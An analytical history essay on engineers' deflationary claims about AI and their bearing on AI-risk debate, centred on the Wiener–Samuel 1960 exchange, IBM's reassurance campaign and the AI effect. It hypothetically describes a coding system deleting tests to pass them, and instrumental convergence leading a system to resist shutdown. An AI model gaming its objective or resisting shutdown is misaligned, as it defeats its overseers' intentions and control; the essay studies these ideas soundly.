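# Engineers' deflationary views of AI and their influence on debates about AI risk

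## What a deflationary view of AI is, and how it bears on risk

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, and usually then train further to be useful. In 2026, an engineer can truthfully describe a leading model either as a program that predicts the next word or as a system that can carry out a day's software work. People who treat the first description as complete hold a deflationary view of artificial intelligence (AI), which is the view that an AI system is nothing more than some familiar, unthreatening process, such as arithmetic, rule-following, statistics or text prediction.

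Such claims are older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) cites this passage as an early warning against hype. Since the 1950s many people who build computers have made similar claims to customers, journalists and legislators, and they have often been right that promises were exaggerated.

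Their claims also bear on the debate about AI risk. Some researchers fear that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because people misuse it on a large scale. The most serious concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A listener who hears that the machine only does arithmetic may conclude that these fears are based on a misunderstanding, but whether that follows depends on what exactly the speaker is claiming.

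The two descriptions of the language model are compatible because they apply to different things. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that, strictly speaking, a language model is a function that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. It does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system such as a chatbot, though people also call the larger system a "language model". The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) describes what the larger system adds in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Software around the model treats some of its output as commands, for example to search a database. It carries out each command, adds the result to the model's next input and calls the model again. In programming, for example, the model writes code, receives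 the error message and writes a correction. Each call still predicts the next token, but the loop as a whole can work as a controller that picks actions based on earlier results.

Someone who says "it only predicts words" may be making any of four claims, which speakers often fail to distinguish. One is that the system only does statistics, which is a claim about mechanism. Another is that it cannot perform some task, which is a claim about ability. A third, about agency, is that it has no goals of its own. The fourth, about priority, is that other harms matter more. None of these claims supports a conclusion about catastrophe without a further premise.

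### Mechanism: "it is only statistics"

People who argue that AI is not dangerous because it is "only statistics" assume that a statistical process cannot do the things that would make a system dangerous. They usually leave this premise unstated. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), call the omission the "Redescription Fallacy". A critic redescribes the system as statistical calculation, linear algebra or next-token prediction, and concludes that it could not have some mental capacity. Millière and Buckner hold that the argument works only with evidence that a system of that kind inherently cannot have that capacity.

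*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), by a group of philosophers, makes a related point. It asks why someone who wants to be hard-nosed should stop at next-token prediction and not call the model a mere number cruncher. Most people would reply that "number cruncher" leaves out what developers optimized the numbers to do. Anyone who gives that reply accepts that a true low-level description can omit something important, and so needs a separate reason to stop at "next-token predictor". Shanahan has moved in this direction. He once wrote that a bare model does not really know anything because all it does is sequence prediction, and readers took him for a reductionist. He had also written that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and he now says "cast as" would have been better.

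Bender makes a better case that mechanism matters. She argues that people who claim models can "reason" are extrapolating from scores on finite sets of test questions. Without a theory of how a system produces good answers, it remains possible that the system repeatedly outputs likely next words and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. This objection is serious where the reader supplies the meaning, as in conversation. It has less force where success does not depend on anyone's interpretation, as when a program the model wrote either runs or crashes.

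The fact that a language model works by predicting words also doesn't guarantee that it is harmless. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held an airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The harm arose from ordinary word prediction. In Lin's view, people who treat language models as mere parrots understate the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

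### Ability: "it cannot do X", and the AI effect

Claims that AI lacks some ability are easier to test, but they are reassuring only if a dangerous system would need that ability and the gap will last. The gap can close without any change to the model. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, in which researchers connected Codex, a language model for writing code, to public genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

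In a 2024 randomized trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The trial therefore supports both a skeptic's claim that the tool barely helped doctors and an enthusiast's claim that it outperformed them. In a follow-up trial on the same cases, which Lin also describes, the doctor and the model first assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 percent, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources. A claim about AI ability therefore needs to specify which model, tools and people were involved and how they worked together.

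People often stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine acquires it, a tendency researchers call the AI effect. Garson O'Toole (2024) traced early versions of the idea in *Quote: As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*. In 1971 Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with the remark that AI is a collective name for problems that people do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. In 1979 the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" replied that this was not thinking.

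McCorduck also described an "odd paradox" in her book *Machines Who Think*: other fields soon absorbed AI's practical successes, which were then no longer called AI. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter reported a remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler as Tesler's theorem: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler says in his *CV* that his actual words, from about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which is a claim about the concept of intelligence rather than about what software is called. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had already supplied a reason in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). To him, "intelligence" seemed to mean little more than the performances that people respect and do not understand. If so, a performance no longer counts as intelligent once people understand it.

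The AI effect can be read as a bias. Tesler thought that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and so conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a version of the problem that applies to engineers in particular. He wrote that judgments of intelligence depend as much on the observer's state of mind and training as on the object, so one person may see intelligence where another, who has worked out the rules of the object's behavior, does not. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Bernardo Gonçalves (2025) connects this passage with Turing's choice of judges for his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines, and Gonçalves argues that this was partly because he expected experts to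 explain intelligence away.

Gonçalves calls the AI effect the counterpart of the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to see understanding in a simple program. The name comes from ELIZA, a 1966 program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. Users who thought ELIZA understood them were wrong, as Weizenbaum knew from having written its rules. But nobody writes the rules that a language model follows. Its engineers know the training objective and procedure, which is less than Turing's observer knew.

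On the other reading, a machine's success shows that the test was poor. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a study of how researchers measure AI, explains this through two definitions of the field. John McCarthy defined it as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, while Minsky defined it as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Researchers mostly pursue Minsky's goal, and a machine can reach it with a specialized method that works for nothing else. Dropping the task from the list of AI problems is then a correction. Bender makes this argument about conversation. Fluent open-ended conversation looked like a good proxy for thought in 1950, but in her view ELIZA had shown by 1966 that the test required only a simulation of it. Gonçalves replies that Turing excluded machines engineered specifically to pass.

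The history gives some support to each reading. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who debated Turing in 1949, dismissed chess as unimpressive because it was bound by rules. A wish to protect human pride after a defeat cannot explain their view, because no machine beat a world champion until decades later. They asked instead for mastery of language, which machines now have. Gonçalves asks who, before machines mastered it, would have claimed that learning and using language requires no intelligence.

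A third process may be at work. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) proposes that people reserve the word "intelligence" for what is exceptional, so a skill no longer qualifies once everyone can get it from a machine. Its example is numerical calculation, which was prominent in intelligence tests such as L. L. Thurstone's of 1938 but lost that prominence after calculating machines spread. Psychologists have since run experiments that bear on how much of this effect is bias.

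The choice of reading matters less for risk than it may seem, because redefining intelligence does not remove any of a machine's abilities. The AI effect harms forecasting when people dismiss each test only after a machine passes it, since no result can then serve as a warning. A skeptic avoids this problem by saying beforehand which result would count as a warning.

### Agency: "it has no goals", and the basic argument for risk

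A machine without goals of its own is safe only if machines must want things, as people do, before they can do great harm. *No Ghost in the Machine*, in The American Scholar, states this premise explicitly: alarming stories about robots attribute volition to the computer, which "must want to conquer us or replace us". Some popular stories do, but the argument that worries many researchers does not assume that machines have volition or consciousness. It requires only a capable system that pursues a badly specified objective.

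The argument starts from the fact that people must give a system its objective in a definite form, such as an instruction or a score, which seldom captures everything they care about. If a company tells a coding system to make failing tests pass, the system could repair the program or delete the tests. Deleting them satisfies the instruction and requires no malice or inner life. While a system is weak, the gap between instruction and intention does little harm. A more capable system can find more ways to satisfy the instruction, including ways its makers did not foresee, and it may have access to money, infrastructure or other computers.

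According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. A system that plans far enough ahead would then have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot complete its task once it is shut down. "Goal" here means only that the system selects actions according to how well they lead to some outcome, as when people say that a chess program is trying to win. The philosophy paper *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a similarly modest way of talking about language models. It uses "deflationism" for the narrower view that attributing mental states to these models is never accurate or appropriate, and it accepts such attributions when they make few metaphysical demands.

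Skeptics can still resist the argument by denying that real systems hold any objective steadily over long periods. Lin describes current language models as lacking unified beliefs or intentions, and a system that does not hold on to an objective has little reason to protect it. Skeptics can also say that a system with a good command of language will work out that the company wanted a repaired program. Defenders of the argument answer that a system may represent what people want even if training has not made it act accordingly. Or skeptics may expect people to notice failures early and correct them. These disputes concern behavior, training and oversight, and experiments can provide evidence on all of them. Saying only that a machine has no desires does not resolve any of them, and it is irrelevant to misuse, where a person supplies the goal.

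### Priority: "other harms matter more"

A person can accept the whole argument above and still think other concerns should come first. Bender lists harms she attributes to the pursuit of general AI: data workers are exploited, data about people is treated as if it were the people themselves, and machine learning makes baseless tasks, such as detecting "criminality" from photographs of faces, seem legitimate. She also argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since McCarthy and his colleagues used it in a 1955 grant proposal, and that talk of thinking machines relies on the public's familiarity with science fiction.

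To conclude that governments should set catastrophic risk aside, a speaker must add that the two concerns compete for the same attention, money or legislation, and that catastrophe is too unlikely or distant to take priority. Whether they compete varies by case, and some measures serve both. Lin notes that NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to document how they adapt a model and to monitor it after release, which would help with both biased and dangerous systems. The judgment that catastrophe is unlikely often rests on an unstated claim about what AI can do, and it can become outdated in the same way. People who put catastrophe first must likewise argue that the concerns compete and that catastrophe should take priority, since the harms on Bender's list are already happening.

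### How to show that a deflationary view had influence

Whether a claim was true is a separate question from whether it changed anything. To show influence, a historian first needs a statement with a known speaker, date and original wording. Attributions are easy to get wrong. In well-known books, Nick Bostrom (2014), Melanie Mitchell (2019) and Mustafa Suleyman (2023) credit McCarthy with the saying that as soon as AI works, no one calls it AI anymore. All three cite a 2012 article, and the earliest attribution O'Toole could find dates from October 2011, after McCarthy's death.

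The statement must also have reached someone with power to act on it, such as a legislator, a funding agency or an executive, and a later decision must cite or echo it. A citation is much better evidence than an echo, because a phrase like "just statistics" circulates widely and an official could have heard it anywhere. The decision could also have other causes. Companies that sell computers benefit when customers don't fear them, and companies facing regulation benefit when legislators think their products are harmless. Officials also weigh budgets, jobs, privacy and foreign competition. The test is whether the decision would probably have been the same without the deflationary claim.

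Lin's study of academic publishers gives examples of deflationary language in rules that the publishers have the power to enforce. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", and its policy and that of the publisher SAGE both state that the models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin does not trace this wording to any particular engineer or scientist, and the policies also rest on concerns about confidentiality and citation that would justify rules on their own. The rules may also have had little effect. In one analysis that Lin cites, about 70 percent of journals had adopted AI policies, yet AI-assisted writing kept rising, with no detectable difference in rate between journals with and without policies.

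The influence of deflationary views is hard to trace because people who hold them usually favor doing less, and institutions seldom record why they did not act. The lack of a record is therefore only weak evidence that a view had no influence, but it does not show that the view had any. Hearings, commissioned reports and veto messages are better sources because they record officials' reasons.

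## The 1950s computer industry and Arthur Samuel's reply to Norbert Wiener

In 1949 the computer consultant Edmund Berkeley published *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, the first popular book about the electronic computer. Magazines soon took up the comparison with the brain. As the historian Nathan Ensmenger recounts in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (2010), *Time* asked "Can Man Build a Superman?" in a 1950 cover story, and *Collier's* later asked whether a mechanical brain could replace its readers. *Fortune* concluded that "office robots" could probably replace office workers.

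The people who sold computers had encouraged these expectations. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, an account of research by the historian Charles Yood, describes consultants who assured executives that the machines would surpass people at a range of business tasks. Wallace Eckert, the chief architect of a computer that IBM installed at its Manhattan headquarters in 1948, said it would need less than two years to predict the moon's position at six-hour intervals for the next century, a job that would take almost 55 years by hand. Such claims excited executives and alarmed their staff. Yood found evidence of the alarm in IBM's archives, in boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that.

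### The reassurance campaign

From the early 1950s IBM tried to persuade the public that computers were not going "to take over the world's affairs from the human inhabitants", a phrase Ensmenger quotes. One of its successes was the 1957 romantic comedy *Desk Set*, which IBM partly sponsored and supplied with equipment, operators and training. Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who installs a computer in a broadcasting company's reference library, and Katharine Hepburn plays the head librarian, who suspects that he wants to put her staff out of work. The computer, nicknamed Emmy, goes haywire when a technician types "Curfew" for Corfu, and is repaired with a bobby pin. At one point it dismisses the whole research staff, the head of the network and Tracy's character, who is not on the payroll. According to Ensmenger, the film's message was that computers were useful but dim-witted servants,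 and unlikely masters.

The campaign was mainly about jobs. Yood describes a public relations effort by the whole business-machine industry, including testimony before Congress, to dispel the myth that the electronic brain destroyed jobs. The campaign only indirectly addressed the worry that machines would take control. Calling a computer a dim-witted servant seems to answer both worries, since a machine too stupid to run a library is presumably too stupid to run anything larger. But this ignores the possibility that a stupid machine could do serious damage by carrying out its instructions.

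Some writers did treat the fears separately. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) distinguished the fear of mass unemployment from the fear that machines would become intelligent enough to reduce most people to a humiliating role. He added a third fear, that people would hand important decisions, including moral ones, to machines because the machines' answers look so neat.

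Some evidence supported the industry's position on jobs. Yood cites a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies that had installed a large computer. The companies laid off nine of the 2,800 employees affected. Yood considers the figure a little misleading, because some companies moved workers to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women they employed. Ensmenger also finds that, outside a few occupations, computers did not displace workers on a large scale in the 1950s and 1960s.

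Describing the computer as a simple servant also suited the machines companies were buying. An engineer who told a customer in 1957 that the machine was only a fast calculator gave better advice than a consultant who called it a brain. By the late 1950s, according to Yood, it was clear that computers had not delivered the office productivity gains salesmen had promised, and companies mostly used them for simple tasks such as payroll. In 1968 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that computer projects were in trouble in all but a few exceptional companies.

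### Did IBM cut its AI research?

According to a popular story, IBM responded to customers' fears of AI with more than publicity. In Rozek's (2014) version, *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed the IBM 701 computer, returned from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, with news that machines would soon do any work a man can do. Frightened customers stopped ordering the 701, IBM announced that it would suspend AI research, and its salesmen told clients that computers can only do what people program them to do. Rozek gives no source, and the detail about orders is doubtful because IBM's game-playing programs of those years already ran on another model, the 704.

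McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* is a better source for the story, and *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University (NCCU) in Taiwan, quotes the relevant passages. IBM's stockholders had challenged its president, T. J. Watson, to explain why the company was wasting money on playing games, chiefly a chess program by Alex Bernstein. Sales executives worried that such programs would make customers feel too threatened to buy the machines. They therefore ran a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron", and Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine does only what people order it to do became a kind of slogan. The quoted passages do not mention a cut in research, for which the NCCU article relies on a 1993 history by Daniel Crevier.

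In her later memoir *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) wrote that she first heard the story from Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote a famous checkers program. In this version, Thomas Watson Sr. feared that loose talk about intelligent computers would scare customers away. But Watson Sr. died in 1956, before Bernstein's chess program became well known, and the NCCU article takes the president in the story to be his son. In 1983 Ralph Gomory, IBM's senior vice-president for science and research, told McCorduck that the company had no bias against AI. He said it had done excellent work on robotics and speech recognition, though it had seen little potential in symbolic reasoning programs until a few years earlier. But McCorduck remembered full-page advertisements from about 1981 in which IBM reassured the public that computers were big dumb machines that could never think.

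The sales campaign is plausible because Ensmenger and Yood independently describe similar efforts. The claim that IBM cut its AI research because customers were afraid is disputed and rests largely on recollection. Rozek, McCorduck and the NCCU article cite no IBM document that orders a cut or tells salesmen what to say. IBM also did not drop the work at once. Samuel published his checkers research in the company's own journal in 1959, and in 1964 Burck described him as a consultant to IBM's director of research. If IBM did cut its AI projects, the stockholders' complaint about wasted money could explain the decision on its own.

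### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

The salesmen's slogan went back to Lovelace's remark of 1843, which concerned a single machine, Babbage's Analytical Engine. In 1949 the physicist Douglas Hartree pointed out that her words did not rule out electronic equipment that would learn or "think for itself". It was an open question whether anyone could build such equipment, though the computers of his day did not seem to have this ability.

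In 1950 Alan Turing agreed with Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence to encourage a belief in thinking machines, and he extended the argument. Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can think for itself, then a suitable program would have made the Analytical Engine do so too.

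Turing also considered a version of the objection in which a machine can never surprise people. He replied that machines surprised him often, usually because he had not worked out carefully what to expect. He thought people who deny this assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. As a demonstration, he described a program he had written for the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

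The maxim that only what someone put into a machine can come out of it may therefore mean that a program's instructions and data determine its output, which is true of Turing's program and of digital computers generally. Or it may mean that people know in advance what the output will be, which is false even for very small programs. Only the second meaning is reassuring, but the usual evidence supports only the first.

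### Wiener's argument in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the journal *Science* published a version on May 6, 1960. Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by rejecting the maxim "in its entirety". He objected above all to the inference that because people had made the machine, they could interfere with it at any time and change its policy. Many had used this reasoning to dismiss the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

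Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand the behavior of any machine they build. But he argued that they might need years or generations to understand what a machine does in minutes. By then it would have finished its task, and their criticism would be useless. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall too late to stop.

His evidence came from games. In ticktacktoe a player can consider every possibility, so a machine can follow a complete theory of the game. No such theory exists for checkers or chess, or for war and business. A machine that plays checkers has to estimate how good each position is, and a common method is to give it a score:

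score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures one feature of the position, such as the balance of pieces or how freely they can move, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. The simplest programs keep the same weights, and opponents find their play rigid. A learning program uses its record of games to find the weights that would best separate the wins from the losses, and continues with those.

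Samuel's checkers program worked on this principle. He gave it the rules, a "sense of direction" and a list of features "whose correct signs and relative weights are unknown and unspecified" (Samuel 1959, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*). He did not tell it whether a feature helped or hurt the player, or how much each one mattered. After 8 or 10 hours of machine play, the program could play better than the person who had written it. Wiener, who put the time at 10 to 20 hours, concluded that such programs escape the completely effective control of their makers and show originality in their tactics and in the weighting of their strategy.

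Wiener acknowledged that the checkers programs were clumsy in the endgame, because most of them used one strategy at every stage, and that chess programs had reached only the level of a fair amateur. Checkers also proves less about control than his wording suggests, since a programmer who loses to his program can still switch it off. The games did show that a machine can outperform its maker with methods the maker did not choose.

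Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would someday decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Humanity would not survive enough real nuclear wars to train such a machine, so the machine would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that won "on points" and destroyed the country. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) places the article at the start of a decade in which fears of automation merged with fears of nuclear annihilation.

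Wiener also had to explain why people might fail to stop a machine that has the wrong objective. He argued that stopping a machine takes both a working switch and timely information that it is going wrong. He compared the lack of such information to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. Automatic programming makes the problem worse, because it leaves the designer without an effective understanding of many of the steps the machine takes to reach its conclusions.

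Wiener illustrated the remaining danger with tales about literal-minded magic. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and a company official brings him that sum as consolation after the factory's machinery kills his son. Wiener wrote that where people cannot intervene in time, they had better make certain beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one they "really desire". He ended by saying that science develops so slowly that a single scientist can see only a small part of where it leads, and that scientists could not always assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

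### Samuel's refutation

*Science* published Samuel's reply on September 16, 1960. Samuel had built the kind of program on which Wiener relied. He also worked for IBM, which was trying to calm the public, though nothing indicates that the company prompted him to reply. In the extracts that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he restated the maxim almost word for word. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions derived from these" according to the programmer's rules. Anyone who believes otherwise, Samuel wrote, must either believe in magic or believe that people's will is an illusion and their actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

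This reply is a fair answer to part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared machines to Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome, who he thought must often have dominated less intelligent masters, and he wrote that Butler's catastrophe came closer as machines became more efficient. But an enslaved philosopher has wishes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a checkers program has any. One of the tales he used has the same weakness, because the genie in the *Arabian Nights* has his own aim, having sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him.

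Samuel also had a good point about responsibility. If a machine's purposes are always someone's purposes, nobody can blame the machine for a bad decision. The tribunal in the Air Canada case reasoned similarly about the airline's chatbot.

But Wiener's main argument holds even if machines have no will, as long as a machine's objective differs from what people want and it acts before they notice. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions allows for this. A program told to win at checkers may derive the aim of capturing a particular piece, which its programmer never considered. In the same way, a program with a badly chosen objective can derive aims that its programmer would have forbidden. The thesis of instrumental convergence later generalized this reasoning.

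Samuel's own checkers paper also makes the maxim hard to apply, because nobody put the final weights into the program. Samuel could correctly answer that he put in the procedure that found them. But "put in" then means only that his rules determined the result, which Wiener had never denied. Wiener's objection was that the programmer would not know the result in time.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about what machines would be able to do than their exchange suggests. Samuel was deflationary about machines' agency but quite optimistic about their abilities. Burck reports that by 1964 Samuel's checkers program consistently beat him, and that he expected businessmen might, within about twenty years, discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees. Samuel also expected people to write programs that would instruct machines to change their own rules and to design more powerful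 machines.

Samuel attributed his defeats at checkers to the machine's memory, accuracy and speed. In a few seconds it carried out a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He offered this as proof that the machine was not categorically superior, but it is also Wiener's premise about time, since a person cannot check such an analysis before the next move.

Samuel's reassurance also depended on the claim that people must understand a process before they can instruct a machine in it. He argued that people would necessarily stay on top, since they would have to develop greater understanding to build better machines. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers. He guessed that the chance of building one was about the same as the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night.

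Burck supported Samuel's guess with an estimate by others that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That total does not follow from the article's figures. At those prices, ten billion cells with 100 connections each would cost about $10 billion. Even with 10,000 connections each, they would cost about $1 trillion, a millionth of the estimate.

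Later engineers showed that the claim about understanding was wrong as a general rule. They have built neural networks that outperform people at many tasks without first understanding how people do them. Engineers choose the training procedure and the data, and training sets the weights, much as it did in Samuel's program but with billions of weights instead of a short list. None of these networks copies the brain, so Samuel's guess about a facsimile may still be right, but he was wrong to argue that builders would necessarily stay ahead of what they build.

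Samuel's other argument, that one must choose between magic and a mechanical view of people, did not persuade everyone even then. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, AI pioneers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, accepted the mechanical view. They held that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes and experience program people too.

### The bottle factory

Part of Wiener's argument holds even if machines have no will, as his plainest example shows. He wrote that an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt from an enormous stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

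Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day at 10 cents each, and customers buy 60,000. The owner then adds 40,000 unsold bottles to his stock each day, at a cost of $4,000. After six months he has about 7.2 million unsold bottles, which cost him $720,000. He is ruined, even though every sentence of Samuel's reply is true of this factory. The machine has no will, works by no magic and has only the intentions the owner gave it.

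The owner could have avoided this by giving the program a better objective, such as profit after storage costs, which would have slowed production. He could also have had a weekly stock report, which would have shown him 280,000 surplus bottles after seven days, at a cost of $28,000, and he could then have changed the program himself. These remedies depend on an accurate statement of what the owner wants and on information that reaches him in time, and the maxim provides neither.

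Samuel's side can reasonably answer, as Burck did in another context, that nothing would make a company more vulnerable to its competitors than handing its judgment to a machine. Most owners also look in the warehouse well before six months have passed. The example therefore illustrates a wrong objective better than speed, since bottles pile up slowly and anyone can count them. Wiener's argument is strongest where events move too fast to supervise and can't be undone, as in his nuclear case.

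The machine in the factory does not resist its owner, who has a working switch but doesn't know he should use it. People who worry about advanced AI today often add that a capable system might try to prevent people from switching it off. Samuel's denial that machines have a will at least addresses that fear, but does not settle it, because instrumental convergence does not depend on a will.

### Samuel's second look in 1981

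On March 4, 1981, two decades after his reply to Wiener, Samuel sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on an earlier Wiener paper, "The Future of Automatic Machinery". Samuel (1981) told Masani that he had found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review. Several drafts of the comments, kept in the same file as the letter, repeat his old view. Samuel was by then at Stanford University and had no employer's computers to sell, which suggests that he had held the view sincerely all along.

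Samuel called the early paper level-headed and contrasted it with the *Science* article, which he thought showed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He called it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that the computer would contribute greatly to human progress. He thought people who followed Wiener were doing science and civilization a disservice by blaming the computer for man's failings.

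The drafts also describe how Wiener underrated computers. In 1952 he thought they were far less complex than the brain, and he did not expect them to take over translation or the work of file clerks and librarians. By 1981 engineers could put so many circuits on a chip that the gap had narrowed greatly, and information processing had become the computer's main use. Wiener was too optimistic only about the automatic factory, because like most people at the time he did not appreciate how hard it is to connect a computer to the physical world. Vision in particular proved difficult even for menial factory tasks.

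These concessions weaken Samuel's case. By Samuel's own account, Wiener was complacent in 1952 because he believed that computers would always be severely limited. Wiener had written then that machines had no independent will with which to threaten people, and embodied only human "stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel noted that computers had since become much more complex, but added that "the conclusion is still valid" without giving a new reason. In one draft he even remarked that recent developments would have greatly increased Wiener's worries.

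The 1952 passage also shows that Wiener agreed with Samuel about the will from early on. He continued to blame people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger of computers getting the upper hand as essentially one of "intellectual laziness".

In the preface to his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener treated unemployment from automation as no longer a conjecture, though the 1961 survey of layoffs hardly supported this. But Samuel did not entirely reject Wiener's work on automation and jobs. He wrote in one draft that the automatic factory was on its way and that Wiener's assessment of its effect on society was still valid.

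Samuel based his 1981 verdict on the fact that no disaster had happened. That counts against any suggestion that machines were about to dominate people. It is weaker evidence against Wiener's conditional warning, because few machines in use by then learned for themselves, acted too fast for people to follow and also controlled something irreversible. But a conditional warning without a date is hard to refute, so Wiener's defenders should explain what would count against him. Fair evidence against him would be a long period in which people used learning machines for fast and consequential work and regularly caught the machines' errors in time. Well-documented harm would support him if a machine had done what its instructions required and people had understood too late what that was.

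A safe outcome would not clearly support Samuel's view, though. In 1964 Burck dismissed David Johnson and Arthur Kobler's similar warning about hasty reliance on computers as one-sided. He argued that the warning showed people were unlikely to overlook the problem, and noted that military and computer experts were already studying the dangers of the machines' speed. If their precautions worked, warnings like Wiener's may have contributed to the safe record that reassured Samuel in 1981.

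## AI winters and the changing name of the field

While IBM presented its computers as simple servants, some leading researchers promised that machines would soon match people. The machines did not do so by the dates they gave, and funders withdrew support. Researchers call such a period of reduced funding and credibility an AI winter, and histories usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Many researchers then avoided the name "artificial intelligence" and grew wary of predicting human-level machines. That wariness may also explain why the field was slow to consider the risks of building them.

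### The forecasts of 1958

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told an audience of operations researchers that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. When Simon and Allen Newell published the talk in 1958, they also claimed that machines that think, learn and create already existed.

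*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes the reaction to the forecasts. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that the claims were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists had a duty to alert intellectual leaders to developments they judged only a decade away. Garvey argues that the forecasts persuaded ARPA, the Defense Department's new research agency, to fund AI at unprecedented levels. But the department had created ARPA in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, so the agency was looking for ambitious technology anyway.

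### Dreyfus's attack

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked the forecasts two years before they were due, relying largely on the researchers' own publications. The chess program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. A leading cyberneticist had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles, and historians credit the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. The geometry program's creator predicted in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, and none did. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and programs still could not reliably choose the right word from context.

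Exaggerated claims about machines also influenced people who warned about them. Dreyfus noted that Norbert Wiener told a symposium in 1959 that chess programs could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle of the game. Wiener overestimated the machines of the time, but his argument about control did not depend on this claim.

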